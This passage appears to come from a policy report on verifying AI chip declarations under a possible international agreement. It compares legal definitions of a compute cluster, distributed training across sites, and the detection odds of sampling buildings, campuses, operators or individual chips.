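Inspectors who sampled individual sites might visit one of the ten, count its 100 chips correctly and leave without knowing that the other nine were working on the same job. They would miss far more in Scher and Thiergart's example of 20 larger sites. If they sampled clusters instead, each cluster's entry would list all its sites, so they could add up the chips and compare the total with the operator's account of what it had trained. Governments and researchers wrote the existing definitions of a cluster for reporting rules, export licenses and a treaty draft, so using them for sampling is an inference.

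One objection is that a limit on total operations doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. A single site with 100 chips can also break the limit if it runs for ten months. Cluster size matters more for the largest runs. 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer who wants to finish sooner has to bring many more chips together.

### Four definitions of a cluster

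The first official American definition came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report large computing clusters. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

- The machines were physically co-located in a single data center.
- A network of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them.
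- Together they could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

The Commerce Department proposed its replacement in September 2024, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second and raised the network speed to more than 300 Gbit/s. It no longer required the machines to be in a single data center, only to be "transitively" connected by data center networking. If A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to one cluster even if A and C have no direct link. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws, summarizes the duty as a quarterly notification, with a quarterly confirmation from companies that had nothing to report. The proposal depended on Biden's order (Freshfields, *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming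 Reporting Requirements*, 2024) and never took effect.

The draft treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" (CCC) as a set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, have more than 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between their servers, or are networked to perform work together. The 16-H100 threshold is deliberately low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 40 percent utilization, would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

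The fourth definition is in force. The export rule of November 2026 relies on the term "linked data centers", defined in section 744.24(d)(2) of the US export regulations. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition as covering networks that connect several data centers' facilities to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says the link can be digital as well as physical. The wording that the law firms quote sets no minimum speed or maximum distance.

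| Definition | Must the chips be in one place? | Connection | Size threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Yes, in one data center | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations a second | 100,000 |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | No | Data center networking over 300 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations a second | 100,000 |
| Draft treaty (2025) | No, but this is enough by itself | Over 25 Gbit/s, or networked to work together | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |
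| Export rule (2026) | No | Sites share resources and workloads as a whole | 12 million TPP used by restricted companies | 758 |

The figures in the last column differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The figures for the first two definitions also depend on how one counts an operation. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100's TPP of 15,832 therefore corresponds to about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The executive order didn't specify which to use, so a company that counted 8-bit operations would have reached the threshold with about 50,000 H100s.

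These thresholds would produce very different sampling frames. Abilene's first building, with 127,000 H100-equivalents, could have been one entry under the executive order. By National Law Review's calculation, five of Nvidia's NVL72 racks are enough to exceed the 2026 threshold, and an Abilene building has room for 700 racks. A single rack is about ten times the draft treaty's threshold. With thresholds this low, nearly every AI data center would contain a cluster, and inspectors would have to use the connection rule to determine where one cluster ended and the next began.

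### Two sites 30 kilometers apart

Suppose a cloud company has two sites 30 kilometers apart, with 500 H100s at each and a fast fiber link between them. The definitions divide the same 1,000 chips as follows:

| Definition | Number of clusters | Over the size threshold? | What else inspectors need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Two | No | Whether each site is a single data center |
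| Commerce proposal | One if the link qualifies, otherwise two | No | The link's speed, and whether it counts as data center networking |
| Draft treaty | One if the link qualifies, otherwise two | Yes, even separately | The link's speed, or whether the sites work together |
| Export rule | One if the sites operate as a whole, otherwise two | Only together | Who uses the chips, how many they use, and in which country |

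The executive order is the simplest to apply, because inspectors can tell from a map that the sites are separate. But under the order, they count as separate even when both spend all year training one model. The two sites together are well below the reporting threshold.

Under the Commerce proposal, a 400 Gbit/s link would probably join the sites into one cluster, but a 200 Gbit/s link would not. The first result is uncertain because a 30-kilometer connection between sites might not count as "data center networking". A regulator would have to settle that before anyone could compile a list of clusters.

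The draft treaty's threshold is so low that both sites would be under continuous inspection whether or not they are linked. But a sample would still be affected by whether the company has one cluster or two, because that determines how many entries the company has on the list.

The 2026 export rule is the only one under which meeting the threshold depends on the link. Each site has about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold of 12 million, but the pair has 15.8 million. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule counts only what companies from China and the other restricted places can use, not all the chips a company has installed.

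If one Chinese company rents 400 chips at each site, it has access to about 12.7 million TPP. A supplier who knows this needs a license to send more chips, assuming the sites count as linked. If the company rents 300 at each, the total is only 9.5 million. If two unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 chips each, it's unclear whether the supplier needs a license, because the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether to add separate restricted customers together (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). If both sites are in the United States, the rule doesn't apply, because nobody has exported the chips.

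Inspectors could measure a link's speed, but it would be harder to establish that two sites operate "as a unified whole", because they would need records of how the company divides its work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the definition to be technically challenging for operators to apply too, and advises them to document their method. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest, which would change their clusters without moving any chips.

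Export officials can accept some of this uncertainty because they have a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. It wants to cover computing power that could run advanced models as well as train them. Two sites that share customer requests but never train a model together could therefore count as linked. Inspectors would want a narrower definition for an agreement limited to training.

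### Clusters that span buildings and cities

Engineers have built clusters larger than one building because they ran out of power, cooling and floor space. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* (2026) describes three layers of network. "Scale-up" links join processors inside a tightly integrated system, such as a rack, and "scale-out" networks join those systems within a data center. "Scale-across" networks extend to other buildings, campuses or regions. In 2026, Google introduced Virgo, a network intended to treat a whole campus as a single system.

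In 2025 Meta described a similar cluster of about 129,000 older chips, H100s, across several of its data center buildings. By the 16-bit count, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to meet the size threshold in Biden's order. But the order also required the machines to be in a single "data center", and left the meaning of that term open. If it meant a building and the chips were spread evenly over five, each building would have had about 26,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of the threshold, and Meta would have had no cluster to report. If a data center could include several buildings, Meta would have had one of the largest clusters in the country.

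Other links cover longer distances. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that WhiteFibre has connected two data centers 83 kilometers apart and sells them as one logical cluster. The link uses 12 strands of "dark" fiber, which a network company has laid and a customer lights with its own equipment. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,100 kilometers apart, to let them work on the same training jobs. Both accounts of what the networks can do come from the companies themselves.

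Distance adds a delay that faster equipment can't remove. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so it takes 0.15 milliseconds to cover 30 kilometers, 0.4 milliseconds to cover WhiteFibre's 83 kilometers and at least 5.5 milliseconds to get from Wisconsin to Atlanta. Engineers therefore try to keep chips that exchange data many times within each training step at the same site. Each site then trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites combine their results at the end of the step.

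Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. According to its 2023 technical report, the network between them was fast enough to keep the sites synchronized. So for at least one leading model, inspectors could not have seen the whole training cluster at a single address.

### How slow a link can be

Two sites that combine their results have to send each other a correction for every parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Let *D* be the amount of data each site sends, *B* the speed of the link, *T* the time the chips spend computing one step, and *H* the number of steps between exchanges. If the chips wait while the data crosses the link, the share of time they spend computing is

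*T / (T + D/(H × B))*

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and corrections of 16 bits each, so that *D* is 1,120 gigabits. If each step covers four million tokens (pieces of text), 1,000 H100s at 40 percent use need about 4.2 seconds for the computing. The link speeds below include the three that appear in the definitions:

| Link speed | Time spent computing, exchange every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 100 steps |
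|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | Under 1 percent | 27 percent |
| 25 Gbit/s | 9 percent | 90 percent |
| 100 Gbit/s | 27 percent | 97 percent |
| 300 Gbit/s | 53 percent | 99 percent |

Real systems do better than this because they can send some results while they compute others. The table also doesn't account for how the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges. If the sites exchange results less often, the combined model may learn less from each step.

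In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that reduces communication between groups of chips. Each group trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In experiments with eight groups, DiLoCo cut communication by a factor of 500, and the models performed about as well as those trained with constant synchronization.

Prime Intellect, a company that organizes training across scattered machines, tested the method in 2024 over ordinary long-distance connections of 127 to 935 megabits per second. In its OpenDiLoCo experiment, the company trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on 32 H100s in Canada, Finland and two American states. Every 500 steps took about 67.5 minutes of computing and 5 minutes of communication, so the chips were idle for about 7 percent of the time.

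The company then trained a ten-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of the time computing when the run spanned the world and 96 percent when they were all in the United States. Training took about 6 × 10²² operations, using the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, with one trillion tokens. A run of that size would require approval under the draft treaty, though it is far below the level the treaty would prohibit.

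These experiments used at most about a thousandth as many chips as Meta's cluster, so they don't show that the largest models would train as well over such slow links. But they do show that a minimum link speed is an unreliable way to define a cluster's boundary. Under the Commerce proposal's 300 Gbit/s threshold, every site in both experiments would have counted as separate. By the calculation above, a developer could also stay below the threshold by linking two much larger sites at 100 Gbit/s, and would lose only 3 percent of its computing time, plus any learning lost because the sites exchange data less often.

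A list of operators would also work poorly for INTELLECT-1. Many independent suppliers contributed computing power to it, so no single operator's declaration would have covered the whole cluster. Only the organizer had a complete record of the participants.

### Regrouping between the declaration and the visit

If a cluster is the set of chips working on one job, it may last only as long as the job. A program called a scheduler assigns machines to tasks. At the two 500-chip sites, it could put all 1,000 chips on one training run on Monday and give each site its own job on Tuesday, without any rewiring.

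The network can change almost as fast. Some data centers use optical switches, which steer light from one fiber to another. Google's Gemini report describes groups of 4,096 TPUs in which these switches can rearrange blocks of 64 chips in about ten seconds. The same machines could be one cluster of 4,096 in the morning and four clusters of 1,024 by the time inspectors arrived. Google also kept a few spare blocks in each group to replace those that failed or needed maintenance, so a cluster's membership can change even when an honest operator is running a single job.

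Changes to clusters between listing and inspection undermine the selection probabilities that sampling depends on. Suppose inspectors list 50 clusters in March and draw five, giving each a one-in-ten chance. By the time they arrive in June, one of the five has split in two, and half of its chips have joined a cluster that wasn't drawn. If inspectors count the whole enlarged cluster, they include chips that had more than one chance of selection. If they count only the chips on the March list, the estimate is valid but describes a cluster that no longer exists.

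More frequent reporting wouldn't help much. The Commerce proposal's quarterly reports would have been far too slow, but even an hour-old list of clusters could be wrong if an operator can rearrange its chips in seconds. An operator that wanted to avoid a visit could also break up a large cluster as soon as inspectors announced that they had drawn it.

The 2026 export rule works better because it doesn't rely on a list made at one moment. A second National Law Review (2026) article explains that if a foreign data center starts to give restricted companies enough computing power to cross the threshold, the change requires a license, even for chips installed earlier. The operator is responsible for complying, so it has to track continuously who uses its chips. Inspectors could check the operator's records for past months, but a dishonest operator would falsify them.

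### Listing the cables instead of the jobs

Defenders of sampling by cluster can reply that the physical network changes much more slowly than the jobs that run on it. A 30-kilometer link needs fiber in the ground and equipment at both ends, and an optical switch can connect only the machines cabled to it. An agreement could therefore define a cluster as all the chips that could work together over the installed network, whatever jobs they are running. Google's group of 4,096 chips would then be one cluster, or part of a larger one, however the switch was set.

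Operators would declare the chips at each site and the speed of every link between sites. Inspectors could then work out the clusters themselves by choosing a minimum speed and joining any sites with a faster link. Suppose four sites have these links:

| Link | Speed |
|---|---|
| A to B | 800 Gbit/s |
| B to C | 100 Gbit/s |
| C to D | 400 Gbit/s |

With the Commerce proposal's minimum of 300 Gbit/s, A and B form one cluster and C and D another, while the draft treaty's minimum of 25 Gbit/s puts all four in one cluster. Whichever speed inspectors choose, each site belongs to exactly one cluster. This lack of overlap is an advantage over a list of jobs.

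Zayo, the network company that owns WhiteFibre's 12 strands, should also have a record of the lease that can help check the declaration. Inspectors at either end could follow the cables from the switches to the wall to see whether any were missing from the declaration. Laying an undeclared cable between two cities would take far longer than changing a scheduler's settings and be much harder to hide.

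The speed of a cable is easier to change, because a company can send more data through fiber already in the ground by installing faster equipment at both ends. A declaration would therefore need to record the equipment as well as the strands, and the company would have to report upgrades before using them. An agreement could also require companies to declare spare strands as if they ran at the highest speed that available equipment could achieve.

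The minimum speed is much harder to choose. If it is high, the list misses sites that train together but exchange data infrequently. OpenDiLoCo, for example, needed less than 1 Gbit/s. If it is low, too many sites are grouped together. Large cloud companies connect their data centers with their own fast networks, so under a transitive rule each company's data centers might form one enormous cluster. Inspectors would then in effect be sampling operators. Links between companies could merge the clusters further.

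These problems are least serious for large installations built for one purpose. Inspectors could list Abilene as one cluster with little dispute over what belonged to it. Two distant sites with a dedicated link, such as Microsoft's, are also easy to identify. Inspectors could include a few such clusters in every sample and send teams to all their sites at once. This approach wouldn't work for the rest of the world's AI chips, many of which companies rent out and reassign between jobs.

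For those chips, a declaration of cables would be more useful alongside a list of buildings than as the sampling frame. When inspectors drew a building, the declaration would show them which other sites its chips could work with and how fast the links were. They could then ask for the job records at both ends of a link and check whether they matched. Estimating the size of whole clusters from a sample of buildings takes further calculation. A training run over the ordinary internet might not appear in the declaration, and to find one, inspectors would have to rely on the records of the developer or the companies that rented it the chips.

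## How the choice of unit changes what a fixed number of visits can detect

The case for each unit has so far rested mostly on whether inspectors can list it, enter it and agree on its boundary. Inspectors also need to know how often a given number of visits would catch a false declaration. To compare the units on this, suppose an agreement covers eight operators, each with five campuses. Every campus has four buildings, and every building has 7,500 declared chips, for a total of 40 campuses, 160 buildings and 1.2 million chips. Real campuses vary widely, but equal ones keep the arithmetic simple.

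Inspectors can count 16 buildings a year. They can draw 16 individual buildings from the list of 160, or draw four of the 40 campuses and count every building on each. We assume that a count always reveals a false entry.

### Four false buildings

Suppose an operator has secretly sold every chip on one campus, so all four of its buildings are empty. Inspectors who sample by campus will discover this only if that campus is one of the four they draw from the 40, a 10 percent chance.

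Inspectors who draw single buildings need to hit any one of the four. It is easier to work out the chance that they miss them all. They leave 144 of the 160 buildings unvisited, so the first empty building escapes with probability 144/160. If it does, 143 of the other 159 buildings are unvisited, so the second escapes with probability 143/159, and so on. The chance of detection is

*1 − (144/160 × 143/159 × 142/158 × 141/157) = 34.7 percent*

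Auditors use the same kind of calculation. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, has a table showing the chance of finding at least one error in a population of 500.

Now suppose the four empty buildings are on four different campuses. The chance for single buildings is still 34.7 percent, because it doesn't depend on where the buildings are. Inspectors who draw campuses now have four chances to pick a bad one:

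*1 − (36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37) = 35.5 percent*

Under either plan, inspectors visit a tenth of the buildings, so they find 0.4 empty ones on average. If they sample whole campuses and all four empty buildings are on one campus, they have a one in ten chance of finding all four and otherwise find none.

An operator that knew inspectors were drawing campuses would therefore keep its cheating to one campus, which would gain it nothing if they were drawing single buildings. The gap between the two methods also grows if the chips stay missing and inspectors make a new draw every year. They would have a better than 90 percent chance of finding the bad campus within six years if they drew single buildings, but would need 22 years if they drew campuses. To reach 90 percent in a single year, they would have to count the chips in 70 single buildings or in 36 whole campuses, which contain 144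 buildings.

### One empty building that can be refilled

If only one building is empty, the two plans are equally likely to find it, since 16 in 160 and 4 in 40 are both 10 percent. This assumes the building is still empty when inspectors count it.

An operator that learns which buildings the inspectors have drawn might have time to bring in the missing 7,500 chips from neighboring buildings. The count would then match the declaration, and the chance of detection would fall to almost zero. The operator would have nowhere to borrow from only if inspectors drew all four buildings on the campus, which has about a one in 14,000 chance of happening. Inspectors who count the whole campus together keep their 10 percent chance, because the campus is 7,500 chips short however the operator arranges them. If four campuses each had one empty building, moving chips would still defeat single-building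 visits, but inspectors counting whole campuses would have a 35.5 percent chance of detecting a shortage.

So the better plan depends on which kind of cheating is easier. An operator that empties a whole campus has no chips nearby to borrow when inspectors arrive, and it loses the business that 30,000 chips would bring in at that site. Refilling a building takes people, time and advance notice. Inspectors unsure which to expect could split their budget between two whole campuses and eight single buildings elsewhere. They would then have a 23.6 percent chance of finding one empty campus and a 5 percent chance of finding one refillable building. Neither chance is high, but an operator could not be sure of escaping detection with either method.

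If inspectors copied each building's serial numbers before the draw, as described earlier for campuses, single-building visits would again have a 10 percent chance of detection unless the operator also swapped the labels.

### One operator out of eight

If inspectors draw one operator and count everything it has, they must count 20 buildings, four more than their budget allows. Counting all 20 would give them a 12.5 percent chance of finding the one empty campus. Counting a random 16 would barely lower that chance, because if the operator they drew has the empty campus, they would miss it only by skipping exactly its four buildings.

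If the four empty buildings are on different campuses, the chance of detection depends on how many operators own them. It is 12.5 percent if one operator owns all four and 50 percent if four operators own one each.

Estimating the total shortfall is a worse problem. Inspectors could multiply what they find by eight, but they would have no basis for a margin of error, because that depends on how much operators differ from each other and they have drawn only one. The usual variance formula divides by the number of units drawn minus one, which here is zero.

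Covering every operator and sampling its buildings works much better. With two buildings from each of the eight operators, the chance of finding the empty campus rises to 36.8 percent, slightly more than with 16 buildings drawn from the whole list. Inspectors can also combine the stages differently, by drawing 16 campuses and counting one building on each, or eight campuses and counting two. The table assumes that nobody refills a building:

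| Plan | Buildings counted | Campuses visited | Four false buildings on one campus | Four false buildings on four campuses | One false building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One building on each of 16 campuses | 16 | 16 | 40.0% | 34.6% | 10% |
| Two buildings from each operator | 16 | About 15 | 36.8% | 34.4–36.8% | 10% |
| 16 single buildings | 16 | About 14 | 34.7% | 34.7% | 10% |
| Two buildings on each of eight campuses | 16 | 8 | 20.0% | 34.9% | 10% |
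| Four whole campuses | 16 | 4 | 10.0% | 35.5% | 10% |
| One whole operator | 20 | 5 | 12.5% | 12.5–50% | 12.5% |

Among the plans that count 16 buildings, the choice of unit makes a large difference only when the false buildings are on the same campus. The chance of detection then depends on how many campuses inspectors reach. Visiting one building on each of 16 campuses gives the best chance because no visit goes to a campus that inspectors have already checked.

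### Counting trips instead of buildings

The plans that reach the most campuses also need the most travel. Sixteen single buildings are on about 14 different campuses on average, compared with four if inspectors draw whole campuses. (The 14 is the 34.7 percent chance that at least one of a campus's four buildings comes up, multiplied by 40 campuses.)

Whether this matters depends on how long a count takes. If each rack holds 72 chips, a building with 7,500 chips has about 104 racks. At the earlier assumption of five minutes per rack, a team of six would finish in about an hour and a half. The team could count all four buildings in a six-hour day, so it would make little sense to fly them to a campus to count only one.

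Suppose instead that the budget is 14 trips, and inspectors count the whole campus each time. They now count 56 buildings:

| Type of cheating | 16 single buildings, about 14 trips | 14 whole campuses, 14 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Four false buildings on one campus | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Four false buildings on four campuses | 34.7% | 83.6% |
| One false building | 10% | 35.0% |
| One empty building, refilled before the count | 0% | 35.0% |

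On these terms, inspecting whole campuses detects every kind of cheating at least as well, and usually far better. Which unit detects more therefore depends on what the budget limits. Inspectors should spread their visits over many campuses if the budget limits how many buildings they can count, and count as much as they can on each trip if it limits the number of trips.

At real sites, either the count or the flight could cost more. At Abilene, the count would cost more because the same team would need eight days to cover the whole campus.

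### The design effect

Inspectors may also want to use the sample to estimate how many declarations are false across all 160 buildings. Drawing whole campuses usually makes that estimate less precise. If buildings on the same campus tend to be alike, the second, third and fourth buildings visited there add less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping raises the variance of an estimate over a simple random sample of the same size. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, an online tutorial, gives the standard formula, which in the notation used here is

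*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

Here *m* is the number of buildings that inspectors count on each campus, and *ρ* (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike buildings on one campus are compared with buildings in general. If ρ is one, the declarations for the buildings on a campus are either all true or all false. If ρ is zero, buildings on the same campus are no more alike than buildings on different campuses.

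With four buildings per campus and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. Dividing 16 by 2.5 gives 6.4, so a sample of 16 buildings on four campuses is as informative as 6.4 buildings drawn independently.

The earlier examples fit the same formula. When all the false buildings are on one campus, ρ is one and the design effect is four, so 16 buildings drawn as whole campuses give only as much precision as four drawn individually. When they are on four different campuses, ρ is about −0.02 because no campus has more than one false building. The design effect is 0.94, so drawing campuses is slightly more precise than drawing single buildings. The chance of detection was also slightly higher, at 35.5 percent compared with 34.7 percent.

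### What other inventories suggest about ρ

Nobody appears to have published a value of ρ for chip declarations, which is unsurprising when no inspectorate has yet checked any.

The closest measured values may be from shops. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65 percent were inaccurate. Differences between stores accounted for 2.7 percent of the variation in these errors, while differences between product categories accounted for 26.4 percent. These shares work much like ρ values of 0.027 for records from the same store and 0.264 for records from the same category.

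Grouping visits by campus would only slightly reduce what they can detect if chip declarations resembled store records, but the comparison is weak in two ways. First, a building's declaration covers thousands of chips, whereas each record in the study covered one item in one store. Second, store errors come largely from ordinary handling, while an operator that hides chips chooses where to hide them. It could put all the shortfalls on one campus because inspectors had assumed a low ρ.

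The table shows how much the value matters when inspectors count four whole campuses. Its last column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for yes-or-no results that come in groups. In this model, an average of four of the 160 buildings are false, but the number varies by chance, so the figures differ slightly from those for exactly four false buildings.

| ρ | Design effect | Independent buildings that 16 are worth | Chance of finding a false building |
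|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 33% |
| 0.027 (between stores) | 1.08 | 14.8 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 12.3 | 30% |
| 0.264 (between product categories) | 1.79 | 8.9 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 6.4 | 19% |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 10% |

The number of independent buildings is a guide to how precise an estimate is, but only a rough guide to the chance of detection. A sample of 6.4 independent buildings would find a false one about 15 percent of the time, not 19 percent.

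Even a low ρ matters when inspectors check many items in one place. Suppose they read 100 serial numbers in a building and ρ between chips in the same building is 0.027. The design effect is 3.7, so the 100 readings give about as much information as 27 independent ones. Reading more serial numbers there can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 37. Inspectors would learn more about errors across the whole stock by going to another building.

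*The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* (Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues, 2013) examines the trade-off between travel and precision for a health program in Rwanda, where supervisors wanted to check household records kept by community health workers. They could visit 20 households at random, perhaps in 20 different villages, or choose a few health workers and check several households for each. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, checking 15 households for each of three workers kept the risk of a wrong verdict below the same limit as visiting 20 random households.

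That plan needed 45 households instead of 20, but it was cheaper when travel was the main expense. If reaching a worker's area cost $500 and each household cost $10, the total was $1,950, compared with $10,200 for 20 households in separate areas. At $300 per area and $50 per household, the cheapest plans used four or five workers. Using only two would have required 68 households per worker, more than a worker normally has.

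The ρ of 0.1 was an assumption there too. When Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues simulated higher values, plans with four workers were more likely to exceed the permitted risk of error than plans with nine, even though the four-worker plans checked more households in total. An inspectorate that doesn't know ρ therefore has a reason to visit more campuses than the cheapest plan calls for, at least until it can estimate ρ from its own results.

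### Drawing chips from a register

Some researchers would sample chips from a register instead of sampling places. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, describes the most detailed version of this approach. Shavit mainly aims to catch forbidden training runs, partly by checking that chips are where they should be.

In his scheme, built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a short digital fingerprint of the part of an AI model held in the chip's memory. Developers keep records of their training runs, and governments maintain a directory of who owns each chip. Inspectors draw chips at random from the directory and check their serial numbers, partly to confirm that the owners haven't secretly resold them. They then compare the fingerprints with the developer's records and look for signs of tampering.

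Inspectors need to catch only one chip from each large run. To do this with probability *p*, they must sample at least *s* chips in every monitoring period of *Tₘ* days:

*s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))) × Tₘ/T*

*H* is the size of the run in operations, *T* is its length in days, *a* is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, and *C* is the number of chips in the stock. *H/aT* is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing by *C* gives their share of the stock. The term with *e* is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot, if it saves *f* a day on average. With Shavit's values of 0.1 snapshots a day and 30-day periods, this chance is 95 percent. The final *Tₘ/T* lowers the number because a long run goes through several rounds of sampling. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice *H*, since a snapshot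 from the first *H* operations doesn't show that anyone broke the rule.

Shavit calculates that inspectors would need 771 samples a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching training runs of about 10²⁵ operations by an owner with 100,000 H100s. For runs about 30 times smaller, the size of the one that trained OpenAI's GPT-3, they would need 24,300, nearly a quarter of the stock. The number of samples grows in proportion to the stock, so the invented population of 1.2 million chips would need about 9,300 a year for the larger runs, or about 760 a month.

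A random sample of 760 chips would almost certainly include some from each of the 40 campuses. If inspectors traveled to the chips, they would make 480 campus visits a year. Shavit suggests that going to a site may be worthwhile when several of the sampled chips are there. Otherwise, the owner can remove sensitive parts such as storage and send the chips to a neutral inspection site. He expects security-conscious owners to prefer sending chips, because no inspector enters their data centers.

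He estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially at a central location. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 samples and 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Inspectors would find it much harder to check 1,000 chips a year each if they had to travel to every chip.

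### What 100 random chips can find

Inspectors who only want to know whether declared chips exist can draw far fewer. In the invented population, 100 random chips would be in about 75 buildings on about 37 of the 40 campuses. If four buildings are empty, 2.5 percent of the chips are missing, and the chance that at least one of the 100 is among them is

*1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ = 92 percent*

The chance of detection is the same whether the empty buildings are on one campus or four. If only one building is empty, the chance is 47 percent. Full counts of sixteen buildings, covering 120,000 chips, had a chance of only about 35 percent when several buildings were empty and about 10 percent when one was.

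The 100-chip sample does so well because it sends inspectors to so many places. They can see that a building is empty without counting its chips. Drawing only 17 chips would take them to about 14 campuses, as many as a sample of 16 single buildings does, and would give them the same 35 percent chance of finding the empty campus.

Full counts are better for finding small shortfalls. If each of the four false buildings is missing only a tenth of its chips, 3,000 are missing in all, and a random sample of 100 chips has a 22 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Fully counting 16 buildings still has a 34.7 percent chance of detecting a shortfall, because a full count finds a shortfall of any size in the buildings it covers.

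Inspectors sampling from a register also can't select a chip that isn't on it, whereas counting the chips in a building might lead them to notice 500 extra. To address this, Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onward, but he concedes that governments may be unable to locate some of the hundreds of thousands that companies had already sold by 2023.

### Having owners mail in chips

If owners send in the chips, 100 chips from 37 campuses need cost little more than 100 from one. That removes the main reason for drawing places first. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, proposes such a program for exported chips. To have a probability *p* of detecting *N* missing chips in a stock of *S*, inspectors need

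*ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)*

random checks. For 10,000 missing chips in a stock of one million, a 90 percent chance takes 229 checks. In the invented population, it would take 91 checks to detect 30,000 missing chips.

CNAS puts the cost at $200 per check, plus about $10.8 million a year for staff, equipment and spare chips. Once the program exists, a larger sample therefore adds little to the total, which is about $10.9 million for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000.

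Avellar and Grunewald make a similar proposal, in which the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. They don't expect this to disrupt data centers much. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, staff already replaced about nine in every 2,000 chips a year because of faults. CNAS estimates that inspections would add one in 2,000. Both figures concern chips that staff can swap fairly easily. Removing one from a 72-chip rack that works as a single server might interrupt work on the other 71.

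The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but it can't show which building the chip came from. If an operator has moved 7,500 chips from a declared building to a secret site 50 kilometers away, it can retrieve any chip that inspectors request and mail it in on time. A mail-in program could therefore support a limit on how many chips a company may sell abroad, without inspectors first having to sample places. If an agreement also requires knowing where chips are, or what else is beside them, inspectors still have to visit.

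*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits of a chip register, together with physical inspections from factories to data centers. It argues that inspectors would not have to check every chip, because a data center capable of training a leading model needs so many chips that random audits would probably catch their diversion.

Inspectors can also sample chips within a building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests short-notice visits at random times that rely heavily on random sampling. It also describes tampering checks in which inspectors select chips by identifier and the operator gives them access. If a tenth of a building's chips are missing, checking 22 random serial numbers gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors who drew 16 single buildings and requested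 22 chips in each would check 352 chips instead of 120,000. If four buildings each lacked a tenth of their chips, this would reduce the chance of detection only from 34.7 to 31.7 percent.

Inspectors would save most of the counting time, which they could spend on more buildings at the same campus. But if only 1 percent of the chips in a building were missing, 22 checks would find a missing chip just 20 percent of the time, and inspectors would need about 229 checks to reach 90 percent.

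## Shared buildings, and units that do not fit inside one another

In the invented population used to compare detection rates, every building had a single operator. Real buildings often house chips belonging to several companies, each of which has more chips elsewhere. Suppose three companies share three buildings:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Building total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
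| Building 2 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Building 3 | 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Company total | 7,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 18,000 |

A developer rents A's 4,000 chips in building 1 and C's 3,000 chips in building 2, and trains one model on all 7,000. This cluster spans two buildings and two owners.

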